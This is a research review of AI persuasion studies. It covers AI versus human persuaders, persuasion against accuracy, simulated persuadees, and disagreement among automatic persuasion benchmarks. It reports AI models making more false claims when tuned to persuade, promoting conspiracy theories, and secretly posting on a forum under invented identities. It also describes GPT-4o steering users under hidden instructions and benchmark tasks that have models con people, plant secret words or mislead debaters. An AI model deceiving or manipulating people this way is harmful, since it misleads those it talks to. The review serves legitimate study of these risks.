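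Persuadees were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the persuadee's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuadees feeling they had learned a lot. Attitude change therefore can't measure argument quality under any standard that requires true premises. The impressions of raters who don't look anything up can't either, which is a problem for human scores of factual accuracy like those used to check InspireScore.

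The number of claims doesn't explain everything, though. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation were a 54% increase, the debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and between 4 and 5 after it. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The unconstrained AI made three times as many claims as the constrained one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Either people made up for their shortage of facts in some way, or part of the unconstrained AI's advantage came from something other than claims, such as the impression that a long, instant answer makes. It's unclear how people might have made up for it, since those who said they relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts.

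Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could persuade people a little more. A longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people could treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last explanation would mean that people weren't responding to what the claims said, and the data can't separate the three.

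### Training for persuasion lowers accuracy

An earlier study from an overlapping team found the same link between claims and persuasion, with far more people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political positions with 76,977 people in the UK, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so ratings of single texts may miss much of a model's ability to persuade in conversation.

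Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts belief change | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
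| Telling the model to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The information prompt had a similar cost. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

The last row of the table suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to state many facts runs out of ones it can reliably get right. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages over all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. People in the most persuasive conditions therefore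 received about three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

False claims may matter more when the conclusion is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. Prompting the models to provide only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote conspiracies. This fits with the 2025 result. A persuader has little need to lie about tax or housing policy, where plenty of true facts support either side, but has much less true material to support a baseless conspiracy theory.

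### Do messages that people judge more persuasive persuade more?

Before-and-after experiments need thousands of participants, so many researchers instead ask raters or LLM judges how convincing an argument is. Health campaign designers have used the same shortcut for decades to choose between advertisements. Researchers disagree about whether it works.

The strongest evidence against using judged persuasiveness as a substitute for measuring a message's effects comes from a 2018 review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. He examined 151 comparisons between two messages that had data on both judged persuasiveness and an actual outcome, such as attitude, intention or behaviour. The message judged more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of cases, which wasn't significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.05.

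Other researchers had found a clear positive relationship. The 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between judged persuasiveness and attitude. A later review of six studies that followed people who saw anti-smoking messages found that judged persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour. These figures don't contradict O'Keefe's, because they come from comparing people rather than messages. People who rated an advertisement highly were more likely to quit, but as with the two toy speeches about the car ban, the higher-rated message could still be the less effective one. O'Keefe had treated such correlations as relevant evidence in his 2018 review, but later called that reasoning wrong.

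He suggests that ratings may depend more on the rater than on the message. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find any anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker dismisses them all. The first smoker is more likely to have quit six months later, even if none of the advertisements had any effect. He cites several studies in which smokers who had already tried to quit, or who smoked less, rated anti-smoking messages higher.

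Defenders of the shortcut replied in the same year. Joseph Cappella argued that judged persuasiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure, and Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke defended its use in planning public health campaigns by pointing to real campaigns that had succeeded. An earlier paper, *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, analysed two surveys about fear-based messages, with 202 and 204 people, and its results favoured the view that finding a message effective leads to persuasion. But a campaign can succeed even if its designers didn't pick the best of the available advertisements, and a causal link within each person doesn't show which of two messages works better. Some studies cited in support of the shortcut couldn't have tested this, because every participant saw the same materials.

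O'Keefe's 58% may still make ratings look worse than they are. Two advertisements for the same cause often differ little in their effects, so an experiment can easily rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one message is better by 1 point and the experiment measures the difference with a standard error of 2 points. The better message will come out ahead only 69% of the time, so raters who always recognised it would appear to be right in only 69% of comparisons. If the 151 comparisons were independent, the confidence interval around 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. Ratings could therefore be no better than chance, or they could be moderately accurate on a task where nobody could score very high.

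Larger differences in persuasiveness should be easier to detect. When Hackenburg and colleagues constrained their AI, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and persuadees' ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, so judged and actual persuasiveness fell together. But this is only one pair of conditions, and the persuadees knew whether their own minds had just been changed, which an outside rater or an LLM judge wouldn't know.

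Outside ratings may sometimes be too low as well. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments of the kind posted to Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Contractors for OpenAI rated its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and these accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. The gap may not come from measurement alone, because the secret accounts also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. This may have made their arguments more effective.

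### Donations, and the following months

Changing someone's stated opinion is also easier than getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested this with real UK petitions and, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, showed that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations full of information, which change attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act.

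In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different prompt, with instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After each conversation, the person being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. People who talked to the AI were more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more.

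Linch objects that the study overstates this result, since decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The firm's record supports the objection. It raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, about £36 each, and those donors gave their own money rather than part of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers also worked by text in the study, which may not suit their skills.

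In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. 2,782 people from the first three experiments repeated their ratings, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after | Effect months later | 95% confidence interval, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

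Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting this long is hard to explain by persuadees telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The argument is reasonable, but it directly supports only the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 points could be real persuasion that faded, or could partly have been politeness.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later study, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have remained if it had kept shrinking by 60% a month. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. Still, a score taken minutes after a conversation is a poor guide to where opinion will settle.

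### Why an earlier meta-analysis found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared language models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g, which is essentially

g = (mean for AI − mean for people) / standard deviation

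with a small correction for sample size. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, so a g of 0.5 means that the AI's average was half a standard deviation higher. The pooled g was 0.02, or practically no difference.

The results behind that average vary widely. Sampling error doesn't explain about 76% of the variation, so the studies weren't all estimating the same quantity. Seven of the 12 results came from single messages rather than conversations, and most of those used versions of GPT-3. Two of the 12 used ratings of persuasiveness instead of measuring any change in attitude. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but with so few results, a combination of several factors can fit well by chance.

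The meta-analysis's search for studies ended in May 2025, before any of the four experiments against experts, so it provides little evidence about current models in live conversation. It's more useful as a warning about broad claims that AI is or isn't more persuasive than people, since the answer depends on the set-up.

### From paid volunteers to ordinary life

In the autumn of 2026, two writers accepted that AI out-persuades experts in experiments but doubted that it does so elsewhere. Linch rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in general, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Linch counts building relationships, holding attention and mass persuasion as part of persuasion, and a 14-minute text conversation tests few of these.

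Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in that year's US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections and polling errors can have many other causes.

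Tadepalli's figures on reach are more informative. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the voters responded, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Participants in experiments, by contrast, have agreed to pay attention, and being paid helps keep them engaged. If a campaign texted 100,000 people, 1.7% replied, and each person who replied moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion of the whole 100,000 would shift by 0.22 points, or by 0.03 points if the effect then faded as it did in the re-survey.

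Low-cost conversations only partly make up for low reach, because reaching people also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not change campaigning much.

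The best direct test so far is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

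The open conversation confirms the laboratory effect. If attitudes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, the effect would equal about 11 points, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation. But the quiet version may have had a small effect either because people resist arguments slipped into other conversations or because they seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot. A subject that people ask about every week might give a different result.

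Hackenburg and colleagues make several of the same points about their own work, noting that their persuadees chose to take part, that long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness. Their persuaders were strangers to the persuadees, and a friend or a doctor might do better than either a debater or an AI. They disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated open conversations would keep the effect from fading or make it grow.

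## Can a language model stand in for the person being persuaded?

Before-and-after experiments need new people for every comparison, because someone who has already heard the case for a car ban can't respond to it as if it were new. Researchers can reset a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person being persuaded, as often as they like. It's a useful substitute only if the arguments that change its answers also change people's minds.

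### An early attempt that failed

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an experiment with 3,832 participants. It used 56 claims about newer policy issues, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions, because the researchers expected opinions on these to be less fixed. For each claim, three people wrote arguments of about 250 words, and several Claude models wrote others. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, then rated their support again. Each argument's score was the average change in three readers' ratings.

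Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As a control, readers also saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their views barely changed on average.

Anthropic also tried to automate the measurement by using models in place of the readers, but the models' scores did not correlate well with the readers' scores. Anthropic suggests three possible reasons. Models may rate their own arguments as more persuasive than people's arguments, a bias that also appears when LLM judges compare texts. They may agree too readily with whatever argument they receive. Or they may interpret social situations too poorly to judge what persuades people.

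These faults would affect the scores differently. A simulated persuadee that agreed too readily would still rank the arguments correctly if it always moved one point further than people do. Readiness to agree lowers the correlation only if it varies between arguments or pushes many ratings to the top of the scale, where differences disappear. Self-preference would distort comparisons between human and model arguments, which were the main purpose of the experiment. A poor understanding of what persuades people would be the hardest fault to correct, because the persuadee would respond to the wrong arguments.

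Noise in the human scores may also have contributed. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, and each argument had only three readers. If two readers' changes for the same argument correlated at 0.1, the average of three readers' changes would have a reliability of 0.25, and even a perfect simulation would correlate with that average at only 0.5.

### Replies that changed a real person's mind

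On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view, so the forum records which individual arguments persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 2,262 posts where a direct reply had earned this mark without further discussion. They formed 3,016 pairs, each with a successful and an unsuccessful reply to the same post, and showed the replies one at a time to eight models. They told each model that it was the poster and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

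Kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half of the replies had succeeded, the models judged roughly 54% to 59% of them correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In an earlier benchmark, *Measuring And Improving Persuasiveness Of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models were barely better than chance at simulating persuasion, although they were much better at writing persuasive text.

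Of the eight models in the forum study, four accepted too many replies, three accepted too few, and one was balanced. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, but also 75% of those that hadn't. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38% of the first group and 27% of the second.

It's hard to say how bad 59% is, because the study doesn't test how well other people could predict the posters' reactions. The models had no information about a poster beyond the post, and a reply that persuaded someone only after further discussion could count as unsuccessful. The models agreed with each other more than with the posters, with kappas of 0.19 to 0.55. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models share their own way of judging arguments. But the same pattern would appear if the models all predicted a typical reader's reaction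 and individual posters often reacted differently.

The features of the replies give better evidence that posters and models really differ. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. But replies that introduced vocabulary absent from the original post were more likely to persuade posters and less likely to persuade models. Confident wording helped with posters and made no measurable difference to models. Formatting such as bullet points had almost the same estimated effect on both, though the effect on posters narrowly missed statistical significance, so the paper's conclusion that models respond more to formatting is doubtful.

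Models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 41.7% of the time, but persuaded the models only 24.3% of the time on average. The human figure is based on only about 60 replies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 54%. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional experience or a cited authority. About 900 replies combined these signs with reasoning and emotion, and they persuaded posters 57.1% of the time and the models 65.9% of the time. A persuader trained against these models might learn to cite credentials and leave out moving stories, which would make it less persuasive to people.

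The models' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues had them predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 80% of the replies when playing the poster but only 20% as an observer. Its accuracy barely changed, falling from 54% to 53%. The researchers attribute the difference to sycophancy, since a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and may be under more pressure to concede. People tend to show the opposite bias, expecting persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves.

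### Moving too far or too often

Some models playing the person being persuaded change their opinions more than people do. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 dialogues between models with assigned personalities and found larger shifts in belief than in human data. They suggest that training models to be engaging may make them too responsive. Models playing people with particular political views also varied less within each group than real people do. When 266 people discussed controversial topics with a model in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), their opinions barely moved, but the model's responses changed significantly.

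Simulated opinion shifts can look realistic on average even if the individual changes don't. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, and rated it again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

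The models' average shift was only slightly larger than people's. But people more often kept their original opinion, and those who changed it tended to move further than the models did. For example, if two out of ten people move by 3 points, the average shift is 0.6. If seven out of ten simulated people move by 1 point, it is 0.7. The averages are close, but the simulation greatly overstates how many people the argument sways.

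All six models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, and they couldn't predict participants' final opinions without the real starting opinions. Demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. Pohl and colleagues warn that this dependence on real starting opinions is a particular problem for simulations with several rounds. Each later round starts from the opinion the model gave in the previous one, so errors can build up even if the first opinion came from a real person.

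Models also differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate belief change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conditions the model had hidden instructions to steer them. Four models then read the conversations and predicted each person's final rating of a related belief from 0 to 100, given the starting rating. The average rating rose by 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0 and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 6.1. Two of the four models overestimated the change, although the paper's abstract says that models underestimate it.

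The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, compared with 0.14 between GPT-4o's general rating of a conversation's persuasiveness and the size of the change. Still, the predictions were of limited use for individuals. The root mean square error was 20.0 points for GPT-4o and 21.9 for Llama. Predicting the average change for everyone would give an error of about 22, the standard deviation of the changes.

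### What one fixed persuadee measures

Even a persuadee that moves too far could be useful for comparing persuaders if it moved too far by the same amount for all of them. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how much a shift depends on the model that listens and how much on the one that persuades. Their models labelled texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one saw the other's label and explanation, then answered again. The researchers repeated each step ten times per text and measured

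shift = p_after − p_before

where p is the share of the listening model's answers that used the other model's label.

Each model had an average shift as listener and another as persuader on each of three tasks. These averages varied more among listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than among persuaders (0.10). On the sarcasm task, the average shift was 0.89 with Gemma 27B as the listener and 0.28 with GPT-OSS-20B.

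A listener's apparent open-mindedness can depend as much on a small change to the prompt as on which model is listening. When the researchers removed Qwen 72B's own first answer from its prompt, its average shift in response to Llama 70B rose from 0.13 to 0.76. The same change had no effect on Llama's shift in response to Qwen. These were labelling tasks with correct answers, so the figures may not apply to opinions.

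Five of the eight automatic methods compared in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) use a fixed persuadee. To see what this does to a score, we can divide the shift of persuadee i in response to persuader j into three parts:

shift_ij = s_i + q_j + e_ij

Here s_i is how easily persuadee i moves in general, q_j is persuader j's general skill, and e_ij is whatever is specific to that pair. With one fixed persuadee, s_i is the same for every persuader, so it can't change their ranking. But scores from studies with different persuadees can't be compared directly, because a shift of 20 points could come from a skilled persuader or from a persuadee who moves easily.

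The ranking of persuaders is reliable only if influence depends little on who is paired with whom, and Laustsen and colleagues found that it did depend on the pairing. If a persuadee model responds strongly to credentials and weakly to emotion, as many of the forum models did, it will favour persuaders who cite experts, even if people would prefer a moving story. Averaging the shifts of several persuadees helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

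### Why researchers still use simulation

Early results were encouraging. *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal et al., 2023) found that simulated persuadees and human judges favoured the same kinds of argument, although people gave more weight to factual knowledge. But the human judges were rating the arguments, so the study compared the simulated persuadees with people's judgements of persuasiveness, not with changes in their attitudes.

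Simulation is also cheaper and faster than recruiting people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) paid each person $2.50 for a text conversation and surveys that took about nine minutes. They ran 2,430 conversations to compare six persuaders on one simulated persuadee. Paying people for that many conversations would cost about $6,000, which is easier to afford once than for every new version of a model. A simulated persuadee can also start with exactly the same opinion for each persuader.

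Some tests would be unethical to run on people, such as Anthropic's example of running an AI disinformation campaign to see whether it works. Shen and colleagues deceived their participants about the model's incentives, with ethical approval and a full explanation afterwards, but left out high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. They acknowledge that their results may understate the danger of manipulation in a crisis. Researchers could simulate such cases without harming anyone, but they would have no human data to check the simulations against.

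### A persuadee with a network of beliefs

Moore and colleagues tried to build a more realistic persuadee as part of PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking opinion change. Most studies record opinions only before and after a conversation, but PersuasionTrace also records them after every message from the persuader. Of 84 people who discussed with GPT-5 whether social media makes people stupid, about half barely changed their opinion. The others shifted by an average of 44 points out of 100, mostly early in the conversation, and then partly returned to their original view.

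The simulated persuadee stores its opinions in a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans can make someone more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. One language model splits each message into separate arguments and estimates which beliefs each argument affects and how strongly it supports or opposes the persuader's goal. A fixed rule then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

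For an argument in the persuader's favour, the rule multiplies the probability of the affected belief by

1 + f × u

then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The direction and strength of the support is u, which runs up to 1. The force f depends on the argument's relevance and on how well its mix of logic, emotion and authority suits this persuadee.

Suppose a persuadee puts the chance that exhaust fumes make residents ill at 40%. It gives the car ban 70% support if the fumes do make them ill and 30% if they don't, so its overall support is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%. A strong argument about fumes, with f = 0.5 and u = 0.8, multiplies the 40% by 1.4. After rescaling, the belief about fumes is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.60) = 48%. The argument affects support for the ban only by changing this belief, and support rises to 49%.

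Moore and colleagues compared this persuadee with a plain language model and with one whose prompt described the network. One test used a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The table shows how much further the naive persuader moved each persuadee than GPT-5 did, and how the naive persuader ranked against five leading language models.

| Persuadee | Extra movement for naive persuader | Naive persuader's rank | Human-likeness (0 to 100) | Replay error (points) |
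|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | −6.9 points | 6th | 81.3 | 14.3 |
| Model with network in prompt | +9.8 points | 1st | 64.2 | 14.5 |
| Plain model | +7.6 points | 2nd | 64.7 | 14.5 |
| Real people | – | – | 80.0 | 15.1 |

On a motion about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the plain model by less than one point, while a naive persuader that used only repetition moved it by 89. A developer choosing a persuader with the plain model would have preferred the naive one to four of the five leading models. The network at least ranks the naive persuader last, but the rest of its ranking could also be wrong in places, because the researchers didn't test these six persuaders on people.

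The human-likeness scores don't show that the belief network's opinions changed as a person's would. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and the changes in opinion and rated how human they seemed. The network scored slightly higher than real people, but this shows only that its conversations seemed human to another language model.

The replay test checked this more directly. Each simulated persuadee started with the same beliefs as a real participant and talked to a persuader. The researchers then compared its final beliefs, and how they had changed, with those of people who had started from similar positions. The belief network had the smallest error, but it beat the plain model by only a quarter of a point. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal, not a decisive difference.

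All three simulations had smaller errors than the human reference, which used one person's results to predict another's. But a simulation can do well on this test by giving typical answers, without reproducing the split between people who barely move and people who move a long way. For example, if a third of people end at 30, a third at 50 and a third at 70, always predicting 50 gives an average error of 13 points, while using a randomly chosen person's answer as the prediction gives 18. The test also covered only one motion, the one about social media.

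## Nine automatic persuasion measures run on the same fifteen models

A simulated persuadee is only one way to measure persuasion without human participants. A 2026 review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, classifies 30 fully automatic methods from 27 papers. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Kamile Dementaviciute, the review's lead author, and two colleagues compared how different methods rank the same models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. This is evidence against the common reading of the results as measures of a single ability, persuasiveness, because such measures should rank the models in much the same order.

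### The main kinds of automatic score

An automatic score can come from an LLM judge, a simulated persuadee's stated opinions, a smaller model trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, or a fixed rule that checks whether the persuadee did something, such as contribute money to a campaign.

Researchers have compared only some of these methods with human data. According to the review, agreement with people is strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. The strong agreement is mostly with people's opinions of a text, so it supports using the scoring methods to estimate how persuasive people judge a text to be, not how much it changes their attitudes.

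### The nine tasks

Dementaviciute and colleagues chose nine published methods whose code they could run. They left out tournaments, where a model's score depends on which other models take part.

| Task | What the evaluated model does | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite Text | Makes a text more persuasive | Model trained on human choices |
| Rationale | Explains why one of two arguments is better for a speech | LLM judge, comparing it with GPT-4's explanation |
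| Subjective Opinion | Argues for a claim on a social or political issue | Change in the persuadee's stated support |
| Reduce Meat | Encourages someone to eat less meat | Change in the persuadee's stated intention |
| Benign Request | Talks a reluctant person into a harmless request | LLM judge's rating of the attempt |
| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a wrong answer | Whether the persuadee gives that answer |
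| Mislead Debate | Defends a wrong answer against two other models | How far the others move towards it |
| MakeMePay | Plays a con artist asking for a donation | How much of $100 the persuadee gives |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | Whether it succeeds |

The researchers class the first five tasks as rational persuasion, which openly gives reasons, and the last four as manipulation, which deceives or exploits the other party. Benign Request is borderline because its goal is harmless but its prompt offers the model 15 manipulative strategies.

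The fifteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1-mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o was the only LLM judge. Neither was among the models tested. In three of the original methods, each model tried to persuade a copy of itself, so a model that gave in easily could have looked like a good persuader.

### Seven different winners

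Seven models came first on at least one task. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tasks that gave stable results, the rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.25, and the highest for any pair was 0.73. A correlation of 0.25 roughly means that two tasks put about 58% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

With only fifteen models, the average is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so agreement between the tasks could be anywhere from none to moderate.

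Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which ranked near the bottom on nearly every task. Among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation was 0.35. Among the other five, which included the most capable ones, it was 0.00. Five models are very few for a ranking, and these five were closer in general ability than the other ten, which makes any order harder to reproduce. Still, these are the models that regulators worry about most, and the most persuasive of them differed from task to task.

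### Separating disagreement from noise

Two rankings can differ just because each contains random error. A model might do badly on MakeMeSay, for example, because it drew a few difficult words. To find out how much of the disagreement was noise, Dementaviciute and colleagues measured each task's split-half reliability. They randomly divided the task's items into two halves, scored every model on each half, and correlated the scores.

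Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so they adjusted the correlation between the halves with the formula for averaging several raters, using k = 2. They repeated this for 100 random splits. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the whole test is 2 × 0.70/(1 + 0.70) = 0.82.

If r_ab is the correlation between tasks a and b, and r_a and r_b are their reliabilities, then the estimated correlation without noise is

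r_corrected = r_ab / √(r_a × r_b)

Suppose two tasks correlate at 0.25. If their reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, the corrected correlation is 0.25/√0.14 = 0.67, so the tasks might be measuring nearly the same thing with a lot of noise. If their reliabilities are 0.82 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.25/√0.738 = 0.29, so noise explains very little of why the correlation is low.

The real tasks resembled the second case. Eight had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and correcting for noise raised the average correlation between them only from 0.25 to 0.29, even though the researchers used the low end of each reliability's confidence interval to make the correction as large as plausible. They cite 0.7 as a common standard for the correlation between two measures of the same thing.

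The ninth task, Mislead Debate, had a reliability of 0.74, and the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. They had limited each debate message to 512 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), which cut off some answers. When they removed the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21. Removing the limit changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different task.

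Split-half reliability doesn't detect errors that affect both halves equally, such as a judge's preference for longer answers. It can also miss disagreement within a test. In Reduce Meat, the persuadee plays two characters, one easy to persuade and one hard. The overall reliability was 0.82, but the rankings from the two characters correlated at −0.30. Comparing the halves doesn't reveal this disagreement because each half contains conversations with both characters.

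### When a refusal counts as zero

Some models refuse to play a con artist. The researchers scored a refusal or an empty reply as zero, the same as an attempt with no effect. When they recalculated the rankings without refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

A few refusals can greatly lower a rank correlation. If two tasks rank fifteen models identically, except that the best model refuses the second task and comes last, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.63. With only five models, it falls to 0, so refusals may be one reason the tasks agreed so little about the most capable models.

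In the actual data, more than half of the effect came from Claude Fable 5.1 refusing all 50 games of MakeMeSay. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused. The figure of a quarter could therefore change considerably with different models.

It also leaves out indirect refusals, where a model accepts the task but does something else. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting both kinds of refusal, the models declined 12% to 84% of the paragraphs. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81).

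The False Claim score therefore combines two things:

score ≈ share of attempts made × success rate when attempting

GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false claim in about 36% of its paragraphs, and 91% of those succeeded. If its corrections never misled the persuadee, its score would be about 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. A model that supported the false claim in 88% of its paragraphs and succeeded at the median rate of 63% would score 0.55. The second model would look more persuasive, even though it succeeded less often when it tried.

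When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, the task's average correlation with the other reliable tasks rose from −0.26 to 0.38. GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% success rate may still be inflated if the model agreed to support only the more believable falsehoods, since its questions would then be easier than the other models'. A fair comparison would use only questions where every model tried to support the false claim.

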